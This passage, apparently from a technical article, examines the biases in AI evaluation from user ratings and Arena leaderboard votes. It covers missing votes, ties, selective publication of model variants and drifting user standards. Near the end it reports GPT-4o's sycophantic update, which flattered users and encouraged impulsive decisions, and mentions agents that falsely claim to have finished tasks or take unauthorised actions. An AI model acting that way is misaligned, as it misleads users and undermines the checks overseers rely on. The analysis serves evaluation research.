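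### Votes that depend on two answers

When users compare two answers, both answers can affect whether they vote, so a single κ is not enough. Suppose model A gives a good answer and model B a bad one in 24% of comparisons, and the reverse happens in 14%. A should win 63% of the comparisons in which only one answer is good. But suppose B's failures are obvious and A's are subtle, so users vote 20% of the time when only B fails and 10% when only A fails. A then wins a recorded vote in 4.8% of all comparisons and B in 1.4%, so A's recorded win rate is 77%.

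Arena's ranking method can hide this error. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score, s, and sets the log-odds that A beats B to the difference between their scores. Let c be the chance that users vote when a given model is the one that fails. If c depends only on which model failed, the log-odds among recorded votes are

(s_A − log c_A) − (s_B − log c_B)

The log-odds that A beats B in the recorded votes are still a difference between one number for A and one for B, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes perfectly. A model whose failures attract half as many votes gains about 120 points on Arena's scale, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds. More votes of the same kind would make the model's estimated score more precise but would not remove those extra points.

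Ties are also ambiguous. If A wins 40 of 100 votes, B wins 25 and 35 are ties, A's win rate is 62% without the ties and 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win. Even if every winning answer was good and every losing one bad, the share of A's answers that were good could be anywhere from 40%, if both answers in every tie were bad, to 75%, if both were good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties are related more to the question than to the models being equally strong. In three sets of Arena comparisons, 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Among 3,000 comparisons that GPT-4.1 graded for difficulty, ties were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Ratings also predicted later votes slightly better when they weren't updated after ties.

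Bakshi and colleagues found that when two related models are compared, the votes that pick a winner are more one-sided than the models' scores predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For versions of the same model, the size of this effect depends on how the analyst treats ties, so one who drops them may draw a different conclusion from one who counts them as half wins.

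A missing vote is even harder to interpret, because the user may have liked both answers, disliked both or left for an unrelated reason. Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. It started counting these votes in May but ignores comparisons that users skip. Arena found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. It now adjusts for both, which is possible because it records the position and the company. The adjustment doesn't correct for users skipping when they dislike both answers.

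Paired votes are harder for the selection model, because it needs a response rate for each combination of answers. The pattern-mixture model needs only the shares of unvoted comparisons that would have gone to A, to B or to neither, which graders can estimate from a random sample of those comparisons. Chen and her co-authors suggest asking users for a choice and a separate verdict on whether each answer is acceptable. This would settle what a tie means, but only for users who respond.

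### Developers who choose which scores to publish

Developers can also select results on leaderboards. Before a release, a developer can test several variants of a model on Arena under code names and publish only one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 such variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

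Choosing the highest of several noisy scores overstates quality even if the variants are identical. If each score has a standard error of s, the highest is too high by an average of 0.56s with two variants, 1.5s with ten and 2.2s with fifty. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the gap is ordinary noise because the two intervals overlap, but a developer who publishes the higher score exploits that noise.

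The dispute is mostly about how much a developer gains by testing several variants and publishing the best one. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which matches a standard error of about 5 points. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between variants. In that case the published variant is better at winning Arena votes, though possibly not at anything else, and Arena considers this a legitimate use of testing.

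Singh and colleagues also found uneven sampling. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that its regression reweights the votes to keep scores unbiased. Reweighting can correct for which pairs appear, because Arena sets those probabilities, but it can't correct for who votes or recover the scores of withdrawn variants.

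Arena has changed several rules since. In September 2025 it began marking scores from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The site also tightened its policies after Meta tested a version of Llama 4 customised to win votes, which LMArena criticised in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers who publish a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Developers can still test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw unreleased variants.

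Withdrawn variants have no public rows, which is a bigger obstacle for a pattern-mixture model than for a selection model because a pattern-mixture model needs their scores. A selection model could use the known rule, "publish the highest", if Arena disclosed how many variants each developer had tested and how many votes each variant received. Using new votes cast after release is better than using either model, because the developer couldn't have used those votes to choose which variant to publish.

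### Users and standards that change

A correction that worked last year may fail because users have changed. In Arena votes on unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Among 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, and it persisted after adjustments for the language, topic and difficulty of prompts. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

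The conclusion that people became harder to please as AI improved is based on a log that contains only votes, so a change in who votes, or when they vote, could produce the same pattern. If users became about 1.7 times as likely to vote when both answers were bad, relative to other comparisons, the share of votes rating both answers bad would rise from 15.5% to 23.3% even if their standards stayed the same. Following the same voters doesn't rule this out, because they can also leave without voting.

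Both classical models can fail here. Old response rates no longer apply once voting habits change, and a change in standards alters the outcomes among unrated interactions. Reusing old outcomes is still a worse choice for tracking improvement than reusing old response rates, as in the earlier comparison of an old and a new model.

An operator can keep an old model running as a reference. Suppose a random tenth of traffic still goes to the old chatbot, which gets 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down this month, while the new one gets 270 of each. If κ is the same for both models this month, the new model's odds of a good interaction are twice the old one's, whatever the value of κ. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.1 to 3.5 times, because the old model has so few ratings. The comparison would mislead if the new model's mistakes were milder and drew fewer complaints, as in the earlier example of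 a wrongly carried-over κ.

Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction by estimating each month's shift from other unchanged models, which cut the average upward trend from 1.4 to 0.2 points a month. The correction makes scores from different months comparable, but an operator who wants to know how satisfied users are today still needs a fresh anchor set. Prompts can change too. METR's developers reported choosing different kinds of tasks once they had AI agents, so a reference model is eventually given tasks that nobody would have given it when it was new.

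### Ratings that train the model they measure

An AI model trained on ratings can learn to please the people who rate without improving for everyone else. Suppose an update to the example chatbot leaves the response rate at 5.4% and raises the positive share of ratings from 44% to 60%, while the share of unrated interactions that are good falls from 82% to 75%. Overall quality drops from 80% to 74%. A pattern-mixture model that still uses 82% for unrated interactions would give 81%, and a selection model that still uses a κ of 5 would give 88%. The selection model's error is larger because it scales up the change in the ratings to represent the unrated interactions too.

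Such a problem passed OpenAI's checks in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

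Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. These results looked good, as did most automated tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

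The episode shows the danger of using one signal for both training and testing, although OpenAI describes its account of the causes as an early assessment. Holding back some of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training wouldn't have solved the problem, because users would have rewarded the same flattery in the held-back ratings. The test has to measure something that training didn't reward. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good. The episode doesn't show that silent users disliked the new model.

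Leaderboard votes can have the same effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided those wins, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

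### Satisfied users with wrong answers

Even if every user rated every interaction, the ratings would measure satisfaction rather than correctness. Suppose one version of a chatbot satisfies 80% of users and answers 80% of questions correctly, while a more agreeable version satisfies 85% and answers 70% correctly. A perfect correction for missing ratings would show a five-point improvement, even though accuracy fell by ten points. Neither selection models nor pattern-mixture models can fix this, because assumptions about missing ratings cannot turn a measure of satisfaction into a measure of correctness.

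Satisfaction can also depend on when users give their rating. *Who's in Charge?* reported above-average ratings for conversations with the potential to disempower the user. Ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted on distorted advice or adopted a distorted value judgement, but remained above average where they appeared to have adopted a false picture of reality. People may regret an action once they see its results, while someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

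Evaluators measuring correctness should report it separately from satisfaction and base it on expert labels, because AI judges can miss a corrected error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and had two AI models revise them. When only one revision fixed the error, the judge preferred it 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. On real conversations the figures were 34% and 54%, but these are less certain because people often disagreed with the automatic labels for which revisions had fixed the problem.

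Some failures are visible only in records of what an AI system did. A user who believes an agent's deceptive claim to have finished a task may well give the response a thumbs-up. In October 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that uses agents' sessions to look for such claims and for unauthorised actions.
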